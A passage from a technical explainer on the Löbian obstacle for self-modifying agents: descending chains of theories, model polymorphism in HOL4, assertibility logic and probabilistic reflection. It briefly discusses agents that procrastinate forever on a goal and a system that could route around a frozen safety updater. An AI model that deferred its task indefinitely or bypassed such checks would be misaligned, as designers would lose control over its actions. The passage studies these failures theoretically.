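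The notice does not withdraw the earlier variant with whole numbers. According to Squark, this variant does not "lose proof strength" as the original form of parametric polymorphism does, but its agents can procrastinate. Squark did not think this a severe problem, because designers can restrict themselves to goals whose failure always becomes apparent by some definite time. Keeping a rover inside a marked area is such a goal, but having somebody eventually press a button is not, because the button could always still be pressed later.

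### A chain that never reaches the bottom

The countdown from T₇ stops because it has a lowest level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a chain without one, which Soares calls "Marcello's waterfall" after Herreshoff's first name. In this chain, T₀ has a reflection principle for T₁, T₁ has one for T₂, and so on. A rover that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and the chain never runs out.

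The definition looks circular because each theory's axioms mention the next theory and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition. The proof is mainly by Will Sawin and comes from a MIRI workshop in December 2013.

The simplest form of this chain is properly defined but inconsistent. Logicians credit the general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. Each theory in the chain contains PA, and PA proves from the definition that each one proves the next to be consistent. Let D be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent".

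1. Suppose PA proves D. Then every theory in the chain also proves D, and so proves that the next theory is inconsistent.
2. Every theory also proves that the next one is consistent. Hence every theory in the chain is inconsistent, which is what D says.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □D → D. By Löb's theorem, it then proves D.
4. T₀ therefore proves that T₁ is inconsistent. It also proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ is inconsistent.

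This argument depends on PA being able to prove that *every* theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. Herreshoff made this fact unprovable in PA by using a condition unrelated to the agent's goal. Let Q(*n*) be the statement that *n* is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. Q(*n*) can be checked in PA for any particular *n* by decoding the number, but PA cannot prove that Q(*n*) holds for all *n*, since this would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

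The reflection principle in Tₙ now applies only if Q(*n*) is true. A rover that uses T₅ can verify Q(5) and then use the principle as before. The same is true at each other level, but PA can no longer prove that the principle applies at every level. If ZFC is consistent, so are all these theories.

These theories are not sound, however, and they bring back the procrastination paradox. If the button agent uses Tₙ at step *n*, Tₙ's reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁ is enough to justify waiting at every step, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each theory proves that one will.

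### Fallenstein's sound sequence

In a note from the same workshop, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, presents a chain that avoids false theorems by claiming less. Fallenstein developed it with Paul Christiano. Each theory adds a single axiom to PA:

Tₙ = PA + "if Q(*n*), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

As before, Tₙ can check Q(*n*) and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But it has no general principle that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

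The proof that these theories are consistent uses Gödel's theorem. It starts by assuming, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent.

1. If ZFC is inconsistent, some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Let *n* be the smallest. Q(*n*) is then false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing, and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
2. Going back up the chain, Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds that this theory is consistent, and so on up to T₀. This is a finite countdown like the one from T₇, and ZFC can prove that every theory in it is consistent.
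3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too.
5. If some later theory were inconsistent, the theory before it could verify this while also proving the opposite. It would be inconsistent as well, and so would each earlier theory back to T₀. Since T₀ is consistent, they all are.

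Each Tₙ is therefore sound. The only axiom it adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if Q(*n*) holds, and this axiom is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Consistency is enough for an agent to trust its successor about Π₁ sentences, which have the form "for every *n*, this condition holds", where a computer could check the condition for any particular *n*. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ sentence, some number would be a counterexample, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove this by calculation. It would then prove both the sentence and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do. This argument can be carried out in Tₙ, so Tₙ proves that every Π₁ sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true.

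Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a suitable goal. The goal is that at every time *t* the world has not yet been destroyed, and if a computer could simulate the world, it could check this for any given *t*. The old rover can then rely on its successor's proofs that the world will stay safe. The button agent's goal, by contrast, is that somebody presses at some time, which no single observation could show to be false. The rover doesn't trust its successor's proofs of sentences of this kind, so the agents can't use such proofs to put off pressing.

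The theories get weaker along the chain, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does and also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ itself cannot. But Fallenstein shows that their proof-theoretic ordinals, a common measure of strength, stay the same from some point on, since they never rise along the chain and can fall only finitely many times. An agent that starts from that point can have any number of successors with theories of similar strength. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is that of PA throughout the chain, but had not had time to check.

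Despite these good properties, the axioms are odd, because whether the number 5 codes a contradiction in ZFC should have no bearing on what a rover does on Mars. ZFC is not essential, since Fallenstein also gives a version in which Q(*n*) concerns contradictions in T₀ itself, and the consistency of the chain then follows from weaker assumptions. But some condition of this sort seems necessary. Without it, PA could prove that the trust continues through the whole chain, and T₀ would be inconsistent by the argument of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. With it, a rover can verify for a hundred or a million generations that each will be able to trust the next, but cannot prove this for all generations at once.

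### Fitting expected utility into a checkable form

"Do not destroy the world" is a fairly undemanding goal, but the suggester-verifier agent was meant to compare expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares show how to express such a comparison as a Π₁ sentence if the agent discounts the future.

Suppose that each time step *t* brings an expected utility between 0 and 1, and that the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γₜ. The factors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, *c*. The rover may take an action *a* if it can prove that

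γ₀*u*₀(*a*) + γ₁*u*₁(*a*) + γ₂*u*₂(*a*) + … ≥ γ₀*u*₀(*f*) + γ₁*u*₁(*f*) + γ₂*u*₂(*f*) + …

where *f* is the fallback action and *u*ₜ is the expected utility at step *t*. Both sides are infinite sums, so no computer can simply add them up and compare. But it can add up the first few terms and put limits on the rest. Since no step is worth more than 1, the steps after time *M* contribute at most the sum of the remaining discount factors, which is *c* minus the factors up to *M*. Since no step is worth less than 0, they contribute at least nothing. The inequality above is equivalent to this statement:

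For all *M* and *N*, the discounted utility of *a* up to step *M*, plus the sum of the discount factors after *M*, is at least the discounted utility of *f* up to step *N*.

The left side is the most *a* could still be worth, and the right side is the least *f* could be worth. If the utilities, the discount factors and *c* are all rational numbers that a computer can calculate, the computer can check the condition for any given *M* and *N*.

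For example, let the discount factors be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Staying parked brings an expected utility of 0.4 at every step, for a total of 0.4. A proposed drive brings 0.3 at every step. After four steps, the drive has earned about 0.28 and the remaining factors add up to about 0.06, so it can't be worth more than about 0.34. Staying parked has already earned 0.375 by then, so the rover has a counterexample to the claim that the drive is at least as good. If the drive were better than staying parked, no choice of *M* and *N* would produce a counterexample.

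A rover that uses Tₙ can therefore trust its successor's proofs in Tₙ₊₁ about expected utility, and Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to use this to approve rewrites as in their original argument. This trust relies on discounting, because without it the distant future could always outweigh everything the rover had calculated so far, and a finite calculation might never refute a false comparison.

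### How much trust an endless chain can carry

Ideally, each theory in an endless chain of sound theories would prove that the next is sound for all sentences, not just Π₁ sentences. A known result in logic rules this out. A theory is called 2-consistent if it remains consistent when you add all true sentences of the form "for every *m* there is an *n* such that this checkable condition holds". Every sound theory is 2-consistent, but no computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next to be 2-consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) investigates how far this result extends.

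The earlier argument about D helps to explain why. In such a sequence, for every theory there is a proof that the next one is 2-consistent. This is a true sentence of the form just described, so we could add it to any theory in the sequence without causing a contradiction. But Herreshoff's condition prevents PA from proving facts of this kind. Once a theory has this fact as an axiom, a variant of the argument of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay yields a contradiction after all.

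A cleverer definition therefore couldn't remove the false theorems from Herreshoff's chain. If each theory has a reflection principle for the next that covers all sentences, it proves that the next is 2-consistent. Because a program can list the theories, there must then be one beyond any given point that isn't 2-consistent, and so is unsound. A theory with such a reflection principle for an unsound one also proves something false, so every theory in the chain is unsound. Fallenstein's sequence avoids this because each theory proves only that the next is consistent.

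*An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) covers richer theories that can also describe sets of whole numbers. It shows that there is no sequence of such theories, even one too complicated for any program to list, in which each theory is sound for a large class of statements about all such sets and proves that the next is too. For agents, the result about listable sequences matters most, because a rover has to be able to work out which theory its successor will use.

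These theorems do not apply to parametric polymorphism, because Tκ proves that it is consistent if κ > 0 but never proves this unconditionally. A rover that uses Tκ must therefore have a goal that any outcome satisfies when κ is 0.

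## Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved with pen and paper that parametric polymorphism is sound. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. Fallenstein's reason for doing this, according to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, was that researchers who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

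The proof assistant HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL). A sentence of Peano arithmetic can make a claim about every number, and a sentence of HOL can also make a claim about every function or every set of numbers. Each object in HOL has a type, such as number, truth value or list of numbers.

### A copy of the logic inside the logic

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to prove, in HOL, sentences of the form "if HOL proves S, then S". This requires two copies of the logic. People write their proofs in outer HOL. Inner HOL is the same logic described as a mathematical object that people can study in outer HOL. For example, *x* + 1 is a number in outer HOL, but its counterpart in inner HOL is a string of symbols, like a phrase in quotation marks.

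Kumar and others, building on John Harrison's work, had already defined the sentences, proof rules and models of inner HOL. A model gives the symbols meaning by assigning a set to each type and an element of that set to each term. Kumar and his colleagues had also proved in HOL4 that inner HOL is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true in every model.

Truth in every model is not quite what a reflection principle needs. Suppose inner HOL proves the quoted sentence "there is no largest prime". The soundness theorem then yields a fact about whichever sets stand for the numbers in a given model. To get a fact about the numbers of outer HOL, you need a model whose sets match them. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds such a model for any suitable sentence S:

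1. A function called to_inner copies the objects of outer HOL into a universe of sets, U. Different objects always have different copies, and each copy carries a label for its type.
2. The program works through S from its smallest parts upwards. For each part, it proves that the quoted version means the same in the model as the original does outside. For example, the meaning of the quoted "*x* + 1" is the copy of the number *x* + 1.
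3. This works only if the model also gives defined words such as "prime" their outer meanings. The program therefore goes through the definitions one by one and adjusts the model to fit each of them.
4. For S as a whole, the result is that the quoted sentence is true in the model exactly when S is true.
5. If inner HOL proves the quoted sentence, then by soundness it is true in this model, and so S is true.

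The program consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, and HOL4 checks each theorem it produces. It also works for false sentences, such as "for every *t*, 1 is not equal to *t* + 1", which fails when *t* is 0. The program can still prove that if inner HOL proves this sentence, then the sentence is true. Because the sentence is false, this in effect shows that inner HOL will never prove it. By Löb's theorem, HOL cannot show this about itself without an extra assumption, so the argument must use one.

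### What the large cardinal pays for

A model of HOL needs a very big universe of sets, and HOL cannot prove that one exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that the size of U is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the kind of infinite size that also came up in the chain starting from ZFC.

A strongly inaccessible cardinal is too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building larger ones. If a set is smaller than the cardinal, so is the set of all its subsets. If you combine smaller sets, and there are fewer of them than the cardinal, the result is smaller too. The size of the set of whole numbers has both properties, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and finitely many finite sets combine into a finite set. The definition therefore also requires the cardinal to be uncountable, meaning larger than the set of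 whole numbers.

Kumar's earlier work assumed the necessary axioms of set theory directly. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that these axioms follow from the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. That assumption is stronger than a model of HOL needs, but set theorists have studied it for a long time, so it is easier to judge than a custom-made list of axioms.

Under the complete reflection principle, if U is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic infinite type, then whatever inner HOL proves about S is true. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because outer HOL proves only that HOL is consistent if such a cardinal exists, and it cannot prove that one does. Anyone who uses the principle must assume that the cardinal exists, and the inner proofs they then trust cannot use that assumption.

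The assumption can't simply be moved into S. If S were, for example, "if U is strongly inaccessible, then the update is safe", the model would have to contain a copy of U inside U, and the program would produce a theorem that applies only if U is smaller than itself. Adding a second universe, V, avoids this problem. Inner HOL can then assume that V is strongly inaccessible, but outer HOL has to assume that both V and a larger U are. Trusting proofs that assume two such cardinals requires assuming three, and so on, as in the countdown from T₇ but with cardinals in place of theories.

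### Leaving the number of cardinals open

Model polymorphism deals with the countdown by proving results for an unspecified number of cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar define a large-cardinal assumption, LCA(*t*), for every whole number *t*. LCA(0) requires only that U be at least as large as HOL's basic infinite type. LCA(*t* + 1) requires that U be strongly inaccessible and have a smaller subset that satisfies LCA(*t*). LCA(3), for example, means there are three strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside another.

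Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, will leave the file alone for *t* updates. The system may install *v* only if it receives a proof in HOL of this sentence:

For every *t*, if LCA(*t*), then Safe(*t*, *v*).

The reflection principle for such proofs is that if inner HOL proves this sentence, then:

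For every *t*, if LCA(*t* + 1), then Safe(*t*, *v*).

To see why it holds, let *t* be 2. If LCA(3) is true, U is large enough to contain a model of inner HOL in which LCA(2) is true. Everything inner HOL proves holds in this model, including "if LCA(2), then Safe(2, *v*)". So Safe(2, *v*) is true in the model, and because the model matches outer HOL, it is true in outer HOL too. The argument is the same for *t* = 10, except that the model contains ten nested cardinals instead of two. The models vary in how many strongly inaccessible cardinals they contain, and a single proof covers them all, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

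Now suppose the old version of the operating system is considering a new version, N, which will follow the same rule for its own updates. The old version needs a proof that LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, N) for every *t*:

1. Reading N's code shows that N itself never overwrites the file. That settles the case *t* = 0, in which no updates take place.
2. For any larger number, write *t* = *s* + 1 and assume LCA(*s* + 1). If N never installs an update, the file is safe by step 1.
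3. If N does install some version W, it has a proof that LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, W) for every *t*.
4. By the reflection principle and LCA(*s* + 1), Safe(*s*, W) is true.
5. N leaves the file alone until W takes over, and W and its successors leave it alone for *s* more updates. So Safe(*s* + 1, N) is true.

Step 4 uses up one cardinal, but W has to be safe for one update fewer than N, so the two offset each other, as in parametric polymorphism. The reflection principle is a theorem of ordinary HOL in which the cardinals appear only as a condition, so N can accept a proof about W that uses the principle in the same way. Parametric polymorphism instead has to add new axioms about κ to the theory.

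The designers can apply the same argument to the first version to show that the file is safe for *t* updates if LCA(*t*) is true. To conclude that the file is safe forever, they have to believe LCA(*t*) for every *t*, which is why the method needs an infinite hierarchy of cardinals. If U contained only five levels, the argument would cover only five updates, and the designers would have no proof that a sixth was safe, although it might be.

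Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal would supply the whole hierarchy. This is a strongly inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals below it equals the cardinal itself. Set theorists often assume that a Mahlo cardinal exists, but the argument needs only one strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it. Still, the designers have to assume far more than is built into any single version's proof checker. Machine-checking can confirm only that safety follows if the cardinals exist.

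If the designers are willing to freeze the update mechanism, one cardinal would be enough for any number of updates. The system could require a proof that each new version is safe until the next update, and check that the new version's update mechanism, including its proof checker, is identical to the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the designers would then have to establish the reflection principle only once.

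For an operating system, that seems a sensible trade-off. Kumar objects to such restrictions for self-improving AI in an interview, *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019). He wants people to be able to build an agent that can create a successor too capable for people to assess directly, and to delegate some of the reasoning about safety to the parent agent. He also thinks that the understanding of self-improvement needed to rule out even one specific kind of modification would probably be enough to solve the full problem. The frozen updater is a partial counterexample, because comparing two pieces of code is easy. But the comparison doesn't stop the rest of the system from building a separate program that ignores the updater, so the safety proof would have to rule that out.

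### What they built and what they planned

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principles in HOL4, including the one for model polymorphism, and published the code. They did not write the operating system. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked experts to assess the work as part of a review of MIRI. One external reviewer wrote in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that they knew of no earlier system that supported arbitrarily many layers of reflection in a general-purpose, machine-checked logic. The reviewer also noted that nobody had tried the method on a self-updating program, and that there seemed to be no runnable proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

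The implementation revealed problems that the theory had not. According to MIRI, the most important came from a feature of HOL also called polymorphism, which lets one definition serve many types. For instance, "length" applies both to a list of numbers and to a list of truth values. The model has to interpret each use separately, but if two types had the same copy in U, the program could treat one use as the other. To prevent this, to_inner labels each copy with its type.

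Fallenstein and Kumar also hoped to build a version of HOL that could extend itself, but they left this for future work. The theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its entire proof checker if they can prove that the new one accepts only what the old one could prove. Fallenstein and Kumar's approach would require only that whatever the new checker accepts is true. The new checker could then prove things the old one could not, which is closer to what a parent wants from a smarter successor.

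They next planned to implement toy agents that reason about changes to themselves, according to *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, the Future of Life Institute's page for a $36,750 grant. The agents were to run in Botworld, a simulated world containing robots that can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. MIRI's *Botworld* describes this world as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules.

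The task was to construct a suggester-verifier robot that could turn itself into another robot of the same design and prove that the new one was safe. "Safe" might mean that a certain other robot never gets destroyed. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, their slides for a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, Kumar and Fallenstein reported that they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the robot and part of a proof that the design was correct. The library for model polymorphism was still in progress. They had also changed their aim from implementing reflective reasoning to assessing how far theorem-proving technology was from being able to do it.

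They gave two examples of what had held them up:

- The robot has to run its suggester. Kumar and Fallenstein did this by pasting the suggester's code into the robot's program. They would have preferred a command that runs code supplied to it, but a verified implementation of such a command was still a research problem.
- The suggester's proofs have to include a complete inner description of Botworld, the robot's utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism. The time their software needed grew faster than the number of definitions, so a proof with twice as many took more than twice as long.

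The slides estimated that the remaining work would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, had also described the project as slow because HOL itself needed further development. One of the missing tools was Candle, a theorem prover for HOL with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, which is now available to download, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*. Language models that write proofs, on which Amin's proposal relies, might reduce the labour further, but the number of cardinals required would stay the same.

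By 2019 Kumar was working on AI safety at DeepMind. In a second interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), he said the goal had been to get a sense of "the gap between the theory and a working implementation". Proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had turned out to be a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what the work would take, but had completed neither the proof nor a prototype agent. That was a useful result for a modest grant, because the team could now estimate the difficulty from experience instead of guessing.

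### The case against nested cardinals

Open Philanthropy's two internal reviewers doubted that the work would matter for AI safety. One suggested settling for a countdown like T₇'s, started as high as necessary. Soares replied that MIRI was not refusing to "pick a big number" for agents it wanted to run. He thought the obstacle reflected a gap in the theory of abstract reasoning, and that a longer countdown would work around the obstacle without explaining it. Model polymorphism doesn't explain it either. It gives every version the same rule, which is more elegant than a countdown, but the designers must still supply the endless stock of assumptions.

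The other internal reviewer thought the problem would probably not arise for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do. Soares largely agreed, remarking that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. He said MIRI was trying to formalize this intuition and had made some progress in its forthcoming work on logical induction. Kumar also suggested in 2019 that logical inductors might provide a satisfying form of self-referential reasoning.

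## Weaker logics, and probabilities in place of proofs

Parametric and model polymorphism leave Löb's theorem in force and work around it. Researchers have also tried to change the formal setting so that the theorem no longer holds or is not an obstacle. The theorem's proof needs a self-referential sentence and three facts about provability, which have counterparts for belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* calls these counterparts necessitation (an agent believes everything its logic proves), distribution (if it believes A → B and believes A, it believes B) and positive introspection (if it believes A, it believes that it believes A).

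### Weaver's logic of assertibility

Weaver's logic, from *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, meets all these conditions. Löb's theorem still holds in it, but Weaver changes the rules for acting so that an agent doesn't need to infer S from □S.

He starts with a simpler problem than approving a successor. Suppose a rover may cross a bridge once it has proved that the bridge is safe. Its assistant, which looks for proofs in the same theory, reports that it has found such a proof. The rover knows that the assistant reports only valid proofs, but it still can't conclude that the bridge is safe without checking the proof line by line.

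The obvious remedy is to let the rover cross if it knows that a proof exists. Weaver describes two cases in which this isn't enough:

- The rover proves that, for every number *n*, it could prove that the bridge will survive *n* crossings. It may still be unable to prove that the bridge will survive any number of crossings.
- The rover proves "either the bridge is safe or there is a proof that it is safe", but can't establish which.

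No consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can always make the missing step in the first case. Such a theory can prove that, for every *n*, it can prove that *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1. (If *n* does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms this. If it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything.) With the missing step, the theory could conclude that no *n* codes a proof of 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

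Ignoring the difference between a claim and its provability would lead to false conclusions. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing "PA proves" from both halves of that statement gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver instead uses □S to mean that S is assertible, or that there is a perfect rational justification for it. His main axiom, which he calls capture, is that if S, then S is assertible. He leaves out the converse, "if S is assertible, then S", because it would vouch for every justification, including those that rely on it. He also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. These omissions matter for a sentence L that means "L is not assertible":

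1. Suppose L. By capture, L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false.
2. By capture again, it is assertible that L is false.
3. If assertible sentences were always true, L could not be assertible, since it is false. But that is just what L means, so L would be true after all.

Without the converse of capture, the argument stops at step 2 and there is no contradiction.

We can extend a theory S such as PA with the axioms for assertibility and a further axiom that all these axioms are assertible. The extended theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible, using an argument that goes line by line through an arbitrary proof. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the theory does not prove that it is consistent.

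Finally, Weaver adds a rule that if proving a sentence permits an action, so does proving that the sentence is assertible. In each of the bridge cases, the rover can prove that the bridge's safety is assertible, so it may cross. Weaver defends the rule by showing that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough, because if the original theory is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

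### Why delegating action is harder

The assistant only supplied information, and the rover decided whether to cross. But a rover that installs new software must vouch in advance for every action the software might take.

Suppose the new rover acts only if it can prove that its action will make it assertible that a goal G is achieved. The old rover knows that whatever the new one proves is assertible, so it can prove that installing the software makes it assertible that G is assertible. But if the old rover follows the same rule, it must prove that installing the software makes G assertible, and Weaver's logic has no axiom for inferring that G is assertible from the fact that it is assertible that G is assertible.

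He solves this by giving each rover its own standard. The first must prove that G holds under κ₁ layers of "assertible", the second under κ₂ layers, and so on, where each number is one more than the next. When the first rover relies on the second's proof, it adds one layer to κ₂, which makes κ₁. Each rover can then approve its successor, provided it can also show that the successor will take some action.

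An endless sequence of this kind can't consist of ordinary whole numbers, because it would reach zero. The axioms are still consistent, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, and any finite part of the sequence can start high enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He admits that the solution is nonstandard, and doubts that a standard one exists unless the problem is fundamentally changed.

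The construction also seems to allow procrastination. Installing the next version counts as an action, so each rover could meet its standard by doing only that. If every rover in an endless line did so, none would achieve G.

### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that drop positive introspection instead, so an agent can believe that a bridge is safe without believing that it believes this. In both logics, the agent knows only true things, believes whatever it knows, and never believes a contradiction.

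The logics differ in how much support a belief needs. In the stricter one, an agent believes S only if its beliefs leave open that it knows S. In the weaker one, only its knowledge has to leave this open. Neither logic lets an agent conclude that it knows everything it believes, because positive introspection would then follow. This limit is realistic, but it doesn't help the old rover much, because the possibility that its successor's conclusions are knowledge is not a strong reason to rely on them.

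More seriously, the knowledge half of both logics is still inconsistent for an agent that can express self-referential sentences, such as a sentence N that reads "the agent does not know N".

1. If the agent knew N, then N would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know N.
2. This is what N means, so we have proved N.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows N, which contradicts step 1.

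Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It doesn't use introspection, so giving up introspection can't prevent it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the axioms, but the models it uses can't include a sentence like N. The paradox doesn't affect the belief half, which doesn't assume that beliefs are true. Avoiding the paradox in the knowledge half would require restricting necessitation or the principle that knowledge is true.

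### Probabilities with a small margin of error

Paul Christiano had the idea of replacing truth with probability, and brought it to a week-long MIRI workshop in November 2012 with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), they spent the week proving one version after another unworkable, and found a promising one a day after the workshop was due to end.

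MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If a language could do this, it could also express "this sentence is not true". One standard response is to discuss the truth of each language's sentences in a richer language. Another is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false, but this leaves many interesting statements about self-reference undefined.

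Christiano and his colleagues instead add to the language a symbol P for the probability that an agent assigns to a sentence, including sentences that mention P. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that such probabilities are coherent when there is a way to distribute a total weight of 1 over all the mathematical models of the language so that each sentence's probability is the weight of the models in which it is true. Every contradiction has probability 0, for example, because it is true in no model.

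The agent's beliefs about P should also match the probabilities it really assigns. The reflection principle is that, for every sentence S and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(S) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(S) < *b*") = 1.

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.7. But it need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

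Yudkowsky illustrates why this matters with a relative of the liar sentence: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

- If the agent assigns it more than 30%, it is certain that it does so. It is then certain that the statement is false and should assign it 0.
- If the agent assigns it less than 30%, it is certain of that too. It is then certain that the statement is true and should assign it 1.
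- The only remaining possibility is exactly 30%. An agent that was certain of this exact value would be certain that the statement is false, which is again a contradiction. But the reflection principle leaves it unsure on which side of 30% the value lies. It can give a 30% chance to being slightly under and a 70% chance to being slightly over, so the statement gets a probability of 30%, as required.

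Christiano and his colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist for all sentences at once. For any coherent assignment of probabilities, there are others that give probability 1 to every true statement placing one of the first assignment's values between two rational numbers. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some assignment has this relation to itself, so it gives probability 1 to every true statement of this kind about its own values.

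The proof doesn't provide a way to calculate these probabilities, so no real agent could use them. An agent that had them would obey the reflection principle in every case, but it couldn't be certain of the principle as a general statement about itself. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that such certainty leads to a contradiction.

### Löb's theorem fails, but the paradox remains

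Löb's theorem does not carry over to this setting, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out. To see this, replace "S is provable" with "S has a probability of at least 90%", and let S be 0 = 1:

1. The agent gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0.
2. By the reflection principle, it is certain that this probability is below 90%.
3. It is therefore certain that if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1. (The "if" part is false, so the whole statement is true.)
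4. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would have to be certain that 0 = 1. In fact, it is certain of the opposite.

The original proof fails at positive introspection. An agent that assigns a sentence a probability of exactly 90% can't always be certain that it assigns at least 90%. It can be certain only that it assigns more than 89.9%, or 89.99%, and so on. Löb's argument requires the same threshold on both sides, so even a tiny loss blocks it.

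This suggested that an agent might be able to trust an identical successor to within any margin of error. Yudkowsky did not claim a solution, which he said would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, this probabilistic system still suffers from the procrastination paradox. Its small margin of error keeps an agent from contradicting itself about its own probabilities, but does not ensure that some agent eventually presses the button.

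Commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* identified another weakness, which affects even a single choice. Suppose option B is worth 5, while option A is worth 10 if a certain self-referential sentence is false and 0 if it is true. The sentence is like the 30% example but with a threshold of 10%, so its probability is 10% and A is worth 9 on average. Yet the reflection principle allows the agent to be certain that it will choose B and also to believe that if it chose A, the sentence would probably be true. A then looks worse than B, so the agent chooses B and never finds out that it was wrong. The principle keeps the agent's beliefs about its actual probabilities accurate, but barely constrains its beliefs about actions it is certain not to take.

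### Reflective oracles

Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein later developed a related tool, the reflective oracle. You can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and this freedom serves the same purpose as the small margin of error.

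*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version of the button example for these oracles. Each agent asks whether a later agent is certain to press the button. If the probability that one will is below 1, the agent must press. Otherwise, it may choose whether to press. Let Bₙ stand for "agent *n* or a later agent presses". A program computes Bₙ by checking whether agent *n* presses or Bₙ₊₁ is true.

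1. Suppose Bₙ had a probability below 1. Then Bₙ₊₁ would too, because Bₙ is true whenever Bₙ₊₁ is.
2. Agent *n* would therefore have to press, which would make Bₙ certain. This is a contradiction.
3. So every Bₙ has a probability of 1, and no agent ever has to press.

All the agents can then wait forever while the oracle keeps reporting that the button is certain to be pressed. Its answers are consistent because each one depends only on the next.

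Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, such as those that discount the future. A commenter on the post wasn't sure that human goals are like this, and asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

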